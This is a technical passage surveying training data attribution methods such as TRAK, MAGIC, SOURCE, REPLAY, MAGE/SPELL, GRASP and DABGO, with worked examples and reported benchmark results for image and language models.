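**Estimate each leave-one-out effect.** Let φ be the projected gradient of the target, φᵢ that of training example i, and Φ the matrix whose rows are all the φᵢ. The score is

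φᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φᵢ × (1 − pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability of the correct class for example i. This simplifies a formula that Pregibon published in 1981, which takes one step of Newton's method toward the solution without example i.

Suppose k is 2 and there are three training examples, with projected gradients (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1), and pᵢ of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.99. The target's projected gradient is (1, 1). ΦᵀΦ is then diagonal, with entries 4 and 2, so the first part of the score is 0.5 for all three examples. Multiplying by 1 − pᵢ gives 0.05, 0.25 and 0.005. The second example scores highest because its pᵢ is lowest. A plain dot product of gradients would rank the first example highest.

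Pregibon's formula also divides by 1 minus the leverage, the same correction that Rubinstein and Hopkins use. Park and colleagues left it out because it made little difference. This makes sense because the average leverage is only about 0.08 with 4,000 dimensions after projection and the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10.

TRAK trains several networks on random subsets of the data, averages each of the score's two factors across the networks, and then multiplies the averages. Averaging reduces the effect of the random seed. Using subsets helps with duplicates, because an example has more influence when its copy is missing from the subset.

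TRAK moves every score toward zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero, so small scores become zero. The L1 penalty in a linear datamodel has a similar effect.

### Speed and accuracy

Park and colleagues compared TRAK with earlier methods on three image datasets and a language task. They report that on CIFAR-10 and the language task, TRAK was as effective as datamodels and 100 to 1,000 times faster to compute. It took about as long as TracIn and influence functions but predicted the outputs of retrained models much better. When they tested how few training examples must be removed to flip a CIFAR-10 prediction, TRAK with 100 networks did about as well as datamodels fitted to 50,000 networks.

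The networks don't all have to come from separate training runs. With 100 checkpoints from five runs, the LDS on CIFAR-10 was 0.329, compared with 0.355 for 100 separate runs. Cutting training short lowered the LDS more. In another experiment with k = 1,000, the LDS was 0.308 when each network trained for 25 epochs, 0.265 for 10 and 0.100 for one.

TRAK's LDS of 0.355 is less impressive than the comparison with datamodels suggests. The test averaged five networks per subset, so noise would have limited even a perfect predictor to about 0.77 on a typical image, by Vary and colleagues' formula. Dividing 0.355 by 0.77 to correct roughly for this noise gives about 0.46. The same correction gave 0.67 for datamodels fitted to 100,000 networks, so TRAK probably matches only datamodels fitted to fewer networks.

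TRAK's individual scores also agree only loosely with datamodel coefficients. Among training images with nonzero coefficients, the rank correlation was 0.26 for TRAK, 0.03 for influence functions and 0.00 for TracIn. Noise in the scores and the coefficients would lower these correlations, but it can't easily explain why TRAK's was so much higher than the other two.

TRAK also worked on CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. Removing the 400 training pairs with the highest TRAK scores, less than 0.5% of the data, lowered the similarity between a target image and its caption by 0.36. Removing the 400 pairs most similar to the target lowered it by 0.11, and removing TracIn's top 400 had no significant effect.

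On these results, TRAK was the best compromise between speed and accuracy in 2023. Ilyas and Engstrom's later method computes the exact derivative through a whole training run. It is more accurate for a single model but harder to apply to many targets.

### Where TRAK's errors come from

Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, analyzed three of TRAK's approximations separately. They compared two extreme cases and found that the true influence is much larger when the target is identical to a training example than when it is unrelated to all of them. The ratio is about ‖β‖, the length of the vector of true parameters, which is large when the model has many parameters.

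The full leave-one-out formula adds almost no error, but linearizing the network adds an error as large as the influence itself, so the sizes of the scores are unreliable. Influential examples still stand out because linearizing distorts their scores and those of other examples by a similar factor.

Projection can destroy this separation. If the model has d parameters, projecting to k dimensions multiplies the score of an identical example by about k/d and that of an unrelated example by about √(k/d). The ratio between the two scores therefore falls from about ‖β‖ to ‖β‖√(k/d). If ‖β‖ is 20, projecting to a hundredth of the dimensions reduces the ratio from about 20 to 2, and projecting to a four-hundredth reduces it to about 1, where the scores no longer distinguish the two examples.

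Tong and colleagues checked this in a simulated three-class problem with 200 parameters. They divided the 5th-percentile score for identical examples by the 95th-percentile score for unrelated ones. A ratio below 1 means the two groups' scores overlap.

| Scores after | Identical, 5th percentile | Unrelated, 95th percentile | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual retraining | 0.111 | 0.067 | 1.66 |
| Linearization | 0.180 | 0.121 | 1.49 |
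| Leave-one-out formula | 0.180 | 0.121 | 1.49 |
| Projection to 150 dimensions | 0.135 | 0.096 | 1.42 |
| Projection to 100 | 0.081 | 0.073 | 1.11 |
| Projection to 50 | 0.042 | 0.047 | 0.89 |
| Projection to 20 | 0.012 | 0.029 | 0.42 |

TRAK is therefore probably better at finding the most influential examples than at predicting the effect of removing a large group, because that prediction adds up the examples' scores and depends on their relative sizes being right.

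In practice, TRAK compresses gradients much more than this simulation did. For a network with ten million parameters, projecting to 4,000 dimensions leaves one dimension for every 2,500 parameters. Averaging over models helps, because unrelated scores partly cancel. If TRAK averaged its finished scores, 100 models with 4,000 dimensions each would preserve the separation about as well as one model with 400,000. But TRAK averages the two factors separately, so some error in the sizes remains no matter how many models it uses.

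The proofs apply only when there are fewer parameters than training examples, but the networks TRAK was designed for usually have far more. Tong and colleagues outline an extension to larger models but don't prove it in full. Their experiments on CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern: the leave-one-out step did no harm, linearization distorted the sizes of the estimated effects, and the rankings got worse when the projection was too small.

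## Differentiating through the whole training run

Influence functions use information only from the end of training, and in deep networks they often fail to predict the effect of retraining. Training consists almost entirely of differentiable steps, so in principle unrolled differentiation can follow the effect of an example's weight through every update and compute its derivative exactly. It doesn't assume that training converged, and as *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* points out, it can capture the effect of batch order.

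The computing resources required had limited exact differentiation to small models. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) knew of no case where it had been used on a model with more than 300,000 parameters. A year later, Ilyas and Engstrom introduced MAGIC, which computes the exact derivative for networks hundreds of times larger.

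### One model or the average of many

The derivative describes one training run, so MAGIC does single-model attribution. Ilyas and Engstrom fix the seed and the data order, so seed noise adds nothing to the prediction error. They remove a picture by setting its weight to zero, which keeps the other pictures in the same batches.

Single-model attribution predicts how one existing network would have behaved if it had been trained without a given picture, whereas a datamodel averaged over many runs predicts how a newly trained network would behave, on average, without that picture.

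Suppose that removing a picture raises the husky's margin by 1 with one seed and lowers it by 1 with another. A perfect datamodel predicts the average effect, which is zero, and is wrong about both networks. A perfect single-model method gives +1 and −1, which average to the datamodel's answer. So single-model answers for enough seeds would solve the averaged problem, but they can't be recovered from the average.

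If you're investigating a mistake by a deployed model, you probably want the single-model answer. If you're choosing data for the next model, which will have a new seed, the average is more useful. Power, Krueger and colleagues propose a third version that predicts how the whole distribution of trained models would shift. They found that influence functions and unrolled differentiation can both predict such shifts.

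### Two training steps by hand

Take a model with one parameter, θ, which starts at 0. The loss on a number x is ½(θ − x)², and the learning rate is 0.5. The first step trains on example A, the number 4, and the second on example B, the number 10. Each gradient is multiplied by the example's weight, w_A or w_B, which is normally 1:

θ₁ = 0 − 0.5 w_A (0 − 4) = 2

θ₂ = 2 − 0.5 w_B (2 − 10) = 6

The target is the number 8, so the final loss is ½(6 − 8)² = 2. To find how this loss depends on the two weights, work backward with the chain rule:

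1. The loss changes with θ₂ at a rate of 6 − 8 = −2.
2. θ₂ changes with w_B at a rate of −0.5(2 − 10) = 4, so the derivative of the loss with respect to w_B is −2 × 4 = −8.
3. θ₂ changes with θ₁ at a rate of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, because the step on B cancels half of any earlier change. The loss therefore changes with θ₁ at a rate of −2 × 0.5 = −1.
4. θ₁ changes with w_A at a rate of 2, so the derivative with respect to w_A is −1 × 2 = −2.

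(TracIn leaves out the third step.) The derivatives are the attribution scores. They predict that removing A raises the loss by 2 and removing B raises it by 8.

| Change to the training data | Predicted loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce B's weight to 0.9 | 2.8 | 2.88 |
| Remove A | 4 | 4.5 |
| Remove B | 10 | 18 |
| Remove both | 12 | 32 |

The derivatives are exact, but the predictions extend them in a straight line, so they get worse as the change gets larger.

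### The memory problem

MAGIC does the same thing on a real network. It works backward through the updates, and at each one it computes one derivative with respect to the weights of the examples in that batch and another with respect to the state before the update. The state includes the parameters and any running averages the optimizer keeps. If an example appears in several batches, its score is the sum of its contributions. One backward pass gives a score for every training example, and MAGIC predicts the output after a removal by subtracting the removed examples' scores from the original output.

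But the backward pass needs the states in reverse order. Recording every operation would take terabytes even for a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Saving only the state after each update takes far less, but still too much for a large model.

### SOURCE: an approximation from six checkpoints

Bae, Lin and their co-authors proposed an approximate solution, SOURCE, in 2024. It divides training into segments and assumes that the average gradient and curvature stay constant within each. It estimates both from a few saved checkpoints (six in the experiments), using EK-FAC for the curvature.

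In the example above, the step on B preserved half of the earlier change. In general, a step with learning rate η preserves a fraction 1 − ησ of any change in a direction where the loss has curvature σ. After K steps, the remaining fraction is about exp(−ηKσ). With a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps, almost nothing remains if the curvature is 1, while 99% remains if it is 0.001.

Adding up an example's contributions over a segment multiplies its average gradient in each direction by

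(1 − exp(−ηKσ)) / σ.

This behaves much like 1/(σ + λ) with λ = 1/(ηK), which is the formula for a damped influence function. Influence functions are therefore roughly SOURCE with a single segment. Damping also reflects the length of training, in addition to being numerically convenient. A short training run makes little progress in flat directions, so an example can't have had much effect there, and λ should be larger.

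SOURCE can also handle training in stages, such as pretraining followed by fine-tuning. With six checkpoints, it takes about six times as much computation as influence functions with EK-FAC. Bae and colleagues report that it predicted the results of retraining better than earlier methods on networks of up to 120 million parameters, especially when training had stopped early or had several stages. But SOURCE estimates an average over training runs, and its assumption of constant gradients and curvature adds error that an exact derivative wouldn't have.

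### REPLAY: rerunning training instead of storing it

MAGIC computes its exact derivatives with REPLAY, an algorithm that Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues introduced in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025). "Metagradient" is their term for a derivative with respect to anything fixed before training, such as data weights or learning rates.

REPLAY relies on training being deterministic, so that any state can be recovered by rerunning from an earlier checkpoint. Suppose training has 1,024 steps. The first run saves a checkpoint every 32 steps. The algorithm then reruns the last 32 steps from the last checkpoint, this time keeping every state, and differentiates backward through them. It deletes those states and does the same for the previous 32 steps, continuing back to the start. At most 64 states are in memory at once.

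For longer runs, REPLAY divides the segments into smaller segments. If it splits each segment into k parts, a run of T steps needs memory for about k log_k(T) states. With k = 32, a run of about a million steps needs 128 states, only twice as many as a run of 1,024 steps. This takes more computation, because REPLAY has to run training 1 + log_k(T) times in total, or five times for the million-step run.

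### How accurate MAGIC is

Ilyas and Engstrom trained a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, and fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, on examples of instructions and answers. For Gemma-2B, they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. For each model, they then removed random subsets of the training data, retrained with the same seed, and compared the resulting losses with MAGIC's predictions.

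With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC's average rank correlation was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 for Gemma-2B. The baselines, TRAK and EK-FAC, reached at most about 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and did no better than guessing on Gemma-2B. MAGIC also predicted the actual size of the losses.

The comparison probably favors MAGIC somewhat, because TRAK is better suited to predicting an average effect than the effect on one network. But that doesn't easily explain why the baselines' predictions also had the wrong order of magnitude.

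MAGIC's accuracy falls as more data is removed, and Ilyas and Engstrom saw a clear decline by the time 20% was removed. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on 500 CIFAR-10 images with ten seeds. The LDS was 0.91 with 1% removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. For a 92-million-parameter language model they fine-tuned on short stories, the LDS was above 0.99 in both cases. Fine-tuning lasted only 256 steps at a very low learning rate, so the model probably stayed close to its starting point, where a linear approximation works well.

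All of these tests removed examples at random, so they are weak evidence about removing a whole group of look-alikes.

### Why training has to be smooth

An exact derivative is useful only if it changes gradually as the data weights change. Engstrom and colleagues found that standard training procedures often produce infinite metagradients, and that even finite ones are generally unhelpful. One possible cause is the repeated multiplication in the chain rule. In the example with A and B, the later step multiplied earlier changes by 0.5. Where the loss curves downward, the factor is greater than 1, and multiplying by 1.1 at each of 1,000 steps enlarges a change about 10⁴¹ times.

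The smoothness measure uses three training runs. The first uses the original data, the second changes the data slightly in a random direction, and the third changes it twice as much in the same direction. If training is smooth, most parameters should move the same way in the second half of the change as in the first. The score measures this agreement on a scale from −1 to 1 and gives more weight to parameters that move more.

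Engstrom and colleagues used this score to choose among variations of a ResNet-9. Wider layers, batch normalization before the activation function rather than after, and smaller final outputs all made training smoother, with only a small loss of accuracy. For the Adam optimizer, Ilyas and Engstrom add a small constant inside a square root so that the update never divides by a number near zero. MAGIC's near-perfect results therefore apply to training procedures that researchers chose or modified to be smooth, and may not carry over to a model trained in the usual way.

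Ilyas and Engstrom found a simpler workaround, which is to train normally for a few hundred steps, treat the resulting model as the starting point, and differentiate only through the remaining steps. MAGIC then misses the influence of any data the model saw in those first steps. This omission matters for a model trained from scratch, but less in fine-tuning, where the question is usually about the fine-tuning data.

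MAGIC also needs the complete training procedure and data, which outsiders usually lack. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2025) addresses the case where only the final model is available. It proposes training the model further and measuring how sensitive it is to each example.

### The cost of many targets

MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for each target, which in practice takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. For one CIFAR-10 image, MAGIC is 20 to 100 times faster than TRAK or EK-FAC. But its compute grows in proportion to the number of targets, while the compute for TRAK and EK-FAC hardly grows. Attributing all 10,000 test images with MAGIC would take the equivalent of 30,000 to 50,000 training runs. The 300,000 runs behind Ilyas and colleagues' datamodels took more compute, but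 they can be reused for any further targets.

The target can also be a combination of outputs. For example, the average loss on a whole test set is a single number, so differentiating it takes only one backward pass. In September 2026, Chen and colleagues used this to estimate scores for many targets from a few passes.

Chen and colleagues arrange the scores in an influence matrix, with one row for each target and one column for each training example. MAGIC computes one row per replay (one backward pass with REPLAY). Because differentiation is linear, a replay can instead compute any weighted sum of rows, such as twice the husky's row minus the wolf's. With 50 replays for 500 targets, they obtain 50 such sums and approximate every row as a combination of them. They find the best combination for each row by adding one forward pass through training per replay.

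### Recovering the matrix and predicting removals

The choice of sums depends on the goal. Suppose there are three targets and two training examples, the rows of the matrix are (10, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1), and you can run only one replay. Using it on the first target recovers 100/102 of the matrix, or 98%, measured by squared entries, but tells you nothing about the other two targets. Using it on the second target recovers only 2% of the matrix, but gives you the right scores for two of the three targets, because the second and third rows are identical.

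Real matrices are even more uneven. In Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment with 1,000 test images, row lengths spanned more than eight orders of magnitude, and the quarter of the images with the longest rows accounted for 99.2% of the matrix. This is probably because the loss on a confidently classified image barely changes when the network does. An error measure based on squared entries gives almost no weight to such images, while the LDS weights every target equally.

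Chen and colleagues therefore developed two methods. MAGE is designed to recover the matrix. It computes the gradients of the targets with respect to the trained parameters and measures the combinations along which those gradients are largest. SPELL is designed to achieve a high LDS. It starts with the same combinations, uses the results to estimate the length of each row, and then rescales the targets so that those with short rows count as much as the others.

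They tested both methods on 500 CIFAR-10 images, with 1% of the training data removed:

| Method | Matrix error, 50 replays | LDS, 50 replays | Matrix error, 100 replays | LDS, 100 replays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| SPELL | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| Random combinations | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| One target per replay | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.34 |

The matrix error is the size of the error divided by the size of the matrix. MAGE recovered the matrix best but was slightly worse than random combinations at predicting removals. SPELL had the highest LDS, but with a tenth of the replays it reached only 0.34, compared with 0.91 for MAGIC's exact scores. On the short stories, it reached 0.39, compared with a ceiling of 0.995.

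Chen and colleagues didn't compare SPELL with TRAK or EK-FAC. In Ilyas and Engstrom's similar test, those methods reached about 0.25 without replays, so SPELL's advantage over them may be modest at this budget.

You can predict which targets MAGE will neglect from the lengths of the targets' gradients, which are available before any replay. Those lengths had almost exactly the same order as the lengths of the rows, with a rank correlation of 0.999 on CIFAR-10.

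### Predicting removals with higher derivatives

MAGE and SPELL make MAGIC's linear prediction with less computation but keep its errors. Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, argues that past a certain number of deletions, the error of additive methods becomes unreasonable and extra computation can't reduce it.

In the example with A and B, if B's weight is 1 − z, the final parameter is 6 − 4z and the loss is 2 + 8z + 8z². Removing B means setting z to 1, which gives the true loss of 18. MAGIC's straight line, 2 + 8z, leaves out the 8z² term and gives 10.

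With n training examples, there are about n² second-order effects and n³ third-order effects, far too many to store. Gunn's method estimates their sum for any group of examples without computing them one by one:

1. Assign a random complex number to each training example. Together these numbers define a direction.
2. Train the model with each example's weight reduced by z times its number, leaving z as an unknown. Every parameter becomes a polynomial in z, cut off at a chosen degree.
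3. Repeat this for many directions and save the polynomials.
4. To answer a question, run the model on the target with these polynomials as its parameters. The output is a polynomial too.
5. Multiply each coefficient by a factor that depends on the random numbers of the removed examples, then combine the results from all the directions.

The last step works because the random numbers for different examples are unrelated. The effects of examples that stay in the training set cancel on average, and the effects of removed examples remain.

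A backward pass starts from one output and finds the effect of every training example on it. Gunn's forward pass starts from one change to the data and finds its effect on every parameter, so nobody has to choose the target beforehand. Suppose an image generator produces a picture that resembles an artist's work. Its developers could use polynomials saved during training to estimate how likely that picture would have been without the artist's images. (Chen and colleagues took the forward pass in MAGE and SPELL from this work.)

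Gunn proves that the prediction error can be made as small as desired if training is stable, which means that higher-order effects shrink quickly enough. The proof covers any target and any small group of removed examples. The number of directions needed grows with the inverse square of the error, so halving the error takes about four times as many. With the constants in the proof, an error parameter of 0.1 and a 1% chance of failure require about 80,000 directions, each of which takes more compute than an ordinary training run. The proof probably overestimates the number needed, since Gunn's own experiment used 500.

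That experiment trained microgpt, a very small language model, for 1,000 steps on a list of names. Gunn removed all 18 names containing the letter "x" and predicted the loss on the name "max". The linear prediction was inaccurate even with exact derivatives, but adding second- and third-order terms brought it closer to the true loss. A test that removed names at random, rather than related names, might have missed this error.

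In the same setup, Gunn estimated the size of higher-order effects up to order 100 and found that they shrank fast enough for the proof to apply to small deletions. But Gunn had modified microgpt to make its training smoother, including the same kind of change to Adam that Ilyas and Engstrom use. It is unknown how quickly higher-order effects shrink in larger models or with more training data.

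## Data attribution for large language models

A language model is usually pretrained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) on billions or trillions of tokens, then fine-tuned on a much smaller dataset. The most accurate attribution results for language models, such as MAGIC's rank correlation of 0.97 on Gemma-2B, come from fine-tuning. There is much less evidence about pretraining.

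### Why language models are harder

In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) note that researchers have computed the LDS for small language models, but they consider the hundreds of retraining runs it requires infeasible for much larger ones.

Gradients also need a lot of storage. In a model with a billion parameters, the gradient for one document takes up 2 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, so gradients for a million documents would take up 2 petabytes. Bergson, the software library from Quirke and colleagues, can compress gradients before saving them, or process documents in a stream and save only their scores.

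Researchers outside the company that trained a model often have only its final weights, as with Llama and Qwen, so they can use MAGIC and SOURCE only on their own fine-tuning runs.

Large collections of text also repeat facts. Dozens of articles may state that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, so removing one of them probably has little effect.

Finally, an answer can be hundreds of tokens long. Most methods average the loss over all of them, which mixes the claim of interest with grammar and filler. For behavior that no reference text captures, Quirke and colleagues generate several answers, have another language model grade how strongly each one shows the behavior, and compute gradients from the grades. (Another option, from Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, in *Concept Influence*, is to attribute a direction in the model's internal representation instead of a single output.)

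### Substitutes for retraining a large model

Researchers can retrain a small model many times and hope that the results carry over to larger ones. They can also fine-tune a model on invented facts, so that they know which documents it learned them from. For example, in *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier wrote 3,537 fake encyclopedia articles for tracing answers to their sources.

Many tests measure how well a method retrieves the documents that support an answer, but a method can do this without detecting any effect of training. Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) found this in *STRIDE* when they leaked benchmark math problems into a model's fine-tuning data. AirRep, a text encoder trained to predict influence, found the leaked copy for 89.8% of the problems the model had memorized and 94.2% of those it hadn't, evidently by recognizing matching text.

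The tail-patch score tests influence with less compute than retraining the model. It measures how much the probability of the output changes after the finished model is trained for one more step on the documents that a method ranks highest. This effect may differ from the effect of removing those documents before training.

### Results for fine-tuned models

In Quirke and colleagues' test on fine-tuned GPT-2, the LDS was 0.98 for MAGIC, 0.39 for SOURCE, 0.26 for EK-FAC and 0.18 for TrackStar, an influence-function method that compresses gradients heavily. Of the methods a user has the resources to run, they generally recommend the one closest to full differentiation through training.

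They also applied MAGIC to a model with seven billion parameters, fine-tuned on 130 million tokens mostly from a dataset related to hazardous biology. Removing the 10% of tokens with the highest scores and retraining raised the loss on a biosecurity test by 0.062, while removing a random 10% raised it by 0.003.

Jiao and colleagues compared attribution methods that need less compute with simple baselines. In one test, they used each method to select fine-tuning data for Llama 3 8B, then tested the resulting model on general knowledge (MMLU), grade-school math (GSM8K) or varied reasoning problems (BBH). LESS is a gradient method that accounts for the Adam optimizer.

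| Selection method | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, average of three runs | 60.2 | 59.6 | 65.6 | 1× |
| BM25 keyword search | 59.5 | 60.2 | 62.5 | 1× |
| Similarity of internal representations, weighted | 62.4 | 59.6 | 66.9 | 6× |
| Similarity of gradients | 58.4 | 57.8 | 65.5 | 11× |
| LESS | 60.0 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 11× |

Neither gradient method beat random selection on any of the three benchmarks. The random runs differed from each other by up to 1.5 points, so most of the differences in the table could be noise.

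The toxicity filtering test measures how well each method ranks unsafe examples first when fewer than 100 are mixed with 10,000 harmless ones. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.01. On Llama 3.1 8B, similarity of internal representations scored 0.989, LESS scored 0.627, and WildGuard, a classifier built to detect harmful text, scored 0.827. When the harmless data included safe replies to harmful requests, representation similarity dropped to 0.585 and LESS to 0.372, while WildGuard scored 0.817.

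Despite this drop, a method could be measuring influence correctly, because the refusals it ranks highly may strongly affect how the model answers harmful requests. But a classifier is probably better for filtering out unsafe text.

The fact-tracing test replaced names in the supporting documents with related but wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft, to make shared wording a less useful clue. Jiao and colleagues conclude that attribution consistently beat the baselines. On Pythia-1B, LESS placed 50% of the supporting documents in its top 50, compared with 38% for representation similarity and 31% for BM25. On Llama 3.1 8B, however, the best gradient method and representation similarity scored almost the same, at 62.6% and 62.5%.

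### Repetition and distractors

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced the Controlled Attribution Benchmark in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* to find out which properties of the training data make attribution fail. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts in two tasks. In one task, each fact gives the value that a made-up function always returns. In the other, each fact is a rule for sorting objects, such as sending vehicles to one of two queues depending on whether they have stalled.

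The researchers varied N, the number of documents that state each fact, from 1 to 50. They measured recall, the share of a fact's N supporting documents that a method ranked in its top N. On the function task, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 with one document per fact to below 0.1 with 50, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. The other gradient methods stayed below 0.35 throughout. Adding distractors, which are documents phrased like the test question but about irrelevant functions, reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero for every N. On the sorting task, no gradient method exceeded 0.32. BM25 did well on both tasks because the invented facts contain distinctive words.

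Some of the decline with repetition may not be an error, since accurate leave-one-out scores for 50 documents that state the same fact would all be close to zero. A method could therefore predict the effect of removing documents well and still fail this test.

### The few tokens that matter

Yu and colleagues found another cause by splitting each document's score into token scores. They used a technique from Roger Grosse and colleagues, who applied EK-FAC to language models in 2023 in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. In a linear layer, a document's gradient is a sum with one term per token, so its influence score is a sum too. (A token's score isn't the effect of deleting that token, because the activations at each position also depend on the text before it.)

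Only a few tokens in a supporting document usually carry the fact, and averaging over all the tokens dilutes their scores. Suppose two tokens in a 100-token supporting document score 5 and the rest score 0. The document's average is 0.1, so it ranks below an irrelevant document in which every token scores 0.2. If the average covers only each document's top two tokens, the supporting document scores 5 and ranks above the irrelevant one, which still scores 0.2.

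The usual training loss makes this worse. For a token to which the model gives probability p,

gradient of cross-entropy loss = (1 − p) × gradient of negative log-odds.

If the model has learned a fact so well that it assigns probability p = 0.99 to the token that states it, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss on that token is a hundredth the size of the gradient of the negative log-odds. A gradient may therefore be small at the end of training only because the model has already learned to predict the token.

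Yu and colleagues therefore replaced cross-entropy with negative log-odds when computing gradients, and averaged only the highest token scores. This is the recall for a plain dot product of gradients on the function task, with 50 documents per fact and distractors:

| Loss | All tokens | Top 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Negative log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Across six methods, the two changes together raised average recall by between 35 and 72 percentage points.

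They also tested the changes by retraining, using Park and colleagues' fact-tracing experiment. Removing the texts that TRAK ranked highest cut accuracy by 8% with its usual formula and by 40% with negative log-odds. For EK-FAC, the two changes together increased the drop in accuracy from 30% to 46%. Choosing only the top tokens made little difference here. Park and colleagues had measured a 34% drop for TRAK, so the 8% baseline looks weak, and the fivefold gain may not carry over to other implementations.

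The benchmark tests only one-token answers. The best number of top tokens also varied between tasks, and it is hard to choose in practice because nobody knows the right documents in advance.

### How much the methods agree

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods that use gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-embedding models, or overlap in wording. They fine-tuned seven models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on each of five datasets, then scored 1,000 random training documents for each of the 35 fine-tuned models. They didn't retrain the models with documents removed, so the study measures only whether the methods agree, not whether they are right.

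The study first compared the representations behind the scores by checking whether two methods treat the same documents as similar. Methods that use the same kind of information mostly agreed. For example, correcting gradients for curvature, as influence functions do, preserved most of the similarities between documents. Yet the rank correlation between influence-function scores and plain gradient similarity was negligible. Methods that use different kinds of information agreed weakly on both document similarities and score rankings.

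For the third measure, Schoenegger and Roth drew 2,000 random pairs of documents for each output and trained a simple classifier to predict which document one method ranks higher, based on the difference between the other method's scores for the two documents. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods of the same kind. For methods of different kinds, it exceeded 65% only when word overlap was paired with text embeddings.

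They interpret high accuracy alongside low rank correlation as agreement on individual comparisons but not on the full ranking. A simpler explanation is that the classifier can learn a negative weight, so it could reach 100% accuracy even if the two methods rank the documents in exactly opposite orders. Two methods might rank documents similarly for some outputs and in reverse for others, which would give high accuracy and an average correlation near zero.

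This matters for anyone who wants to shortlist documents with a method that needs little compute before running one that needs much more. Schoenegger and Roth advise using two methods of the same kind for this. But if the order sometimes reverses, even that shortlist could leave out the documents that the second method would rank highest.

### Short tests of pretraining

To save compute, Jiao and colleagues tested methods for selecting pretraining data in short training runs. They took a model with a billion parameters that had already trained for 30,000 steps, and trained it for 200 more on documents chosen by each method. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 49.8% with random documents, 50.1% to 50.3% with documents chosen by attribution methods, and 50.6% with documents chosen by a classifier that rates how educational a document is.

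These figures use the best setting for how strictly each method keeps to its top-ranked documents. At other settings, attribution sometimes did worse than random selection. The differences are too small, and the runs too short, to show whether attribution should guide pretraining.

### GRASP: adding interactions between documents

Min, Chen and Li (2026), in *GRASP*, estimate how documents interact, so that near-duplicates don't each count in full.

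GRASP runs one trained model on each document and summarizes up to 32 of the document's last tokens with two vectors: the model's final internal state and its prediction errors. Multiplying the state by the error at a token gives the output layer's gradient for that token, so GRASP can use these summaries in place of the full gradient. From them it computes a relevance score for each document and target, and a short vector, φ, for the direction in which the document pushes the model.

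The value of a set of documents is roughly the sum of their relevance scores minus a penalty proportional to ‖φ₁ + φ₂ + …‖². If two documents both have φ = (1, 0), the squared length of their sum is 4. This is 2 more than the total of their separate squared lengths, so the pair incurs an extra penalty proportional to 2. If the vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the squared length of the sum is 2 and there is no extra penalty. Theory doesn't determine how large the penalty should be, so Min and colleagues calibrated it on separate development tasks.

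A test of GRASP compared its predictions with the results of retraining a 50-million-parameter model on different subsets of a pool of 10 billion pretraining tokens. The average rank correlation over five sets of questions was 0.36, compared with 0.17 for TracIn, 0.12 for TRAK and 0.05 for BM25. Preparing GRASP took about a quarter of a day, while TracIn and TRAK each took 2.2 days.

GRASP also computes relevance differently from TracIn, so this comparison alone doesn't show how much of the gain comes from interactions. The model is less than half the size of the smallest GPT-2.

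### DABGO: working backward from an output

Because the Hessian is symmetric, swapping the document and the output in the influence-function formula gives the same number. You can therefore train the model on the output and measure how its loss on each document changes, without computing gradients for the training documents.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, do this in both directions with a method called DABGO:

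1. Take ten gradient steps that make the output more likely, and save the resulting model.
2. Return to the original model and take ten steps that make the output less likely.
3. Measure the loss of both models on every passage in the training data.
4. Rank the passages by the absolute difference between the two losses.

If a passage has a loss of 2.9 under the first model and 3.4 under the second, its score is 0.5. The score is an absolute difference, so it cannot be used to tell whether the passage made the output more or less likely.

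The DABGO experiments used small GPT-2-style models pretrained on either Wikipedia abstracts (230 million tokens) or books (2 million tokens), and compared methods by their tail-patch scores. On Wikipedia, one training step on DABGO's top ten passages changed the probability of an output by 78% on average, compared with 57% for BM25 and 9% for both TrackStar and random passages. BM25 did better when the step used only the top passage. Removing DABGO's top passages and retraining from scratch also raised the loss more than removing the other methods' top passages, but this check covered only four outputs from the model trained on books.

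DABGO has to run two models over the entire training set for every output. A forward pass takes about a third of the compute of a training step, so attributing one output takes roughly two-thirds of the compute of a full pass of training. That is feasible for a training set of 230 million tokens but not for one of trillions.

### STRIDE: a sparse fit to groups of documents

STRIDE, the method from Dagli and colleagues, resembles a linear datamodel but replaces each retrained model with a small correction to one existing model:

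1. Divide the training text into chunks and assign each chunk to 10 of 1,000 overlapping groups.
2. For each group, learn a correction to the model's internal activations that improves its predictions on that group and leaves its other predictions mostly unchanged.
3. Apply each correction in turn and record how the loss on the target changes, which gives 1,000 numbers.
4. Use LASSO to find a sparse set of chunk scores whose sums over the groups match those numbers.

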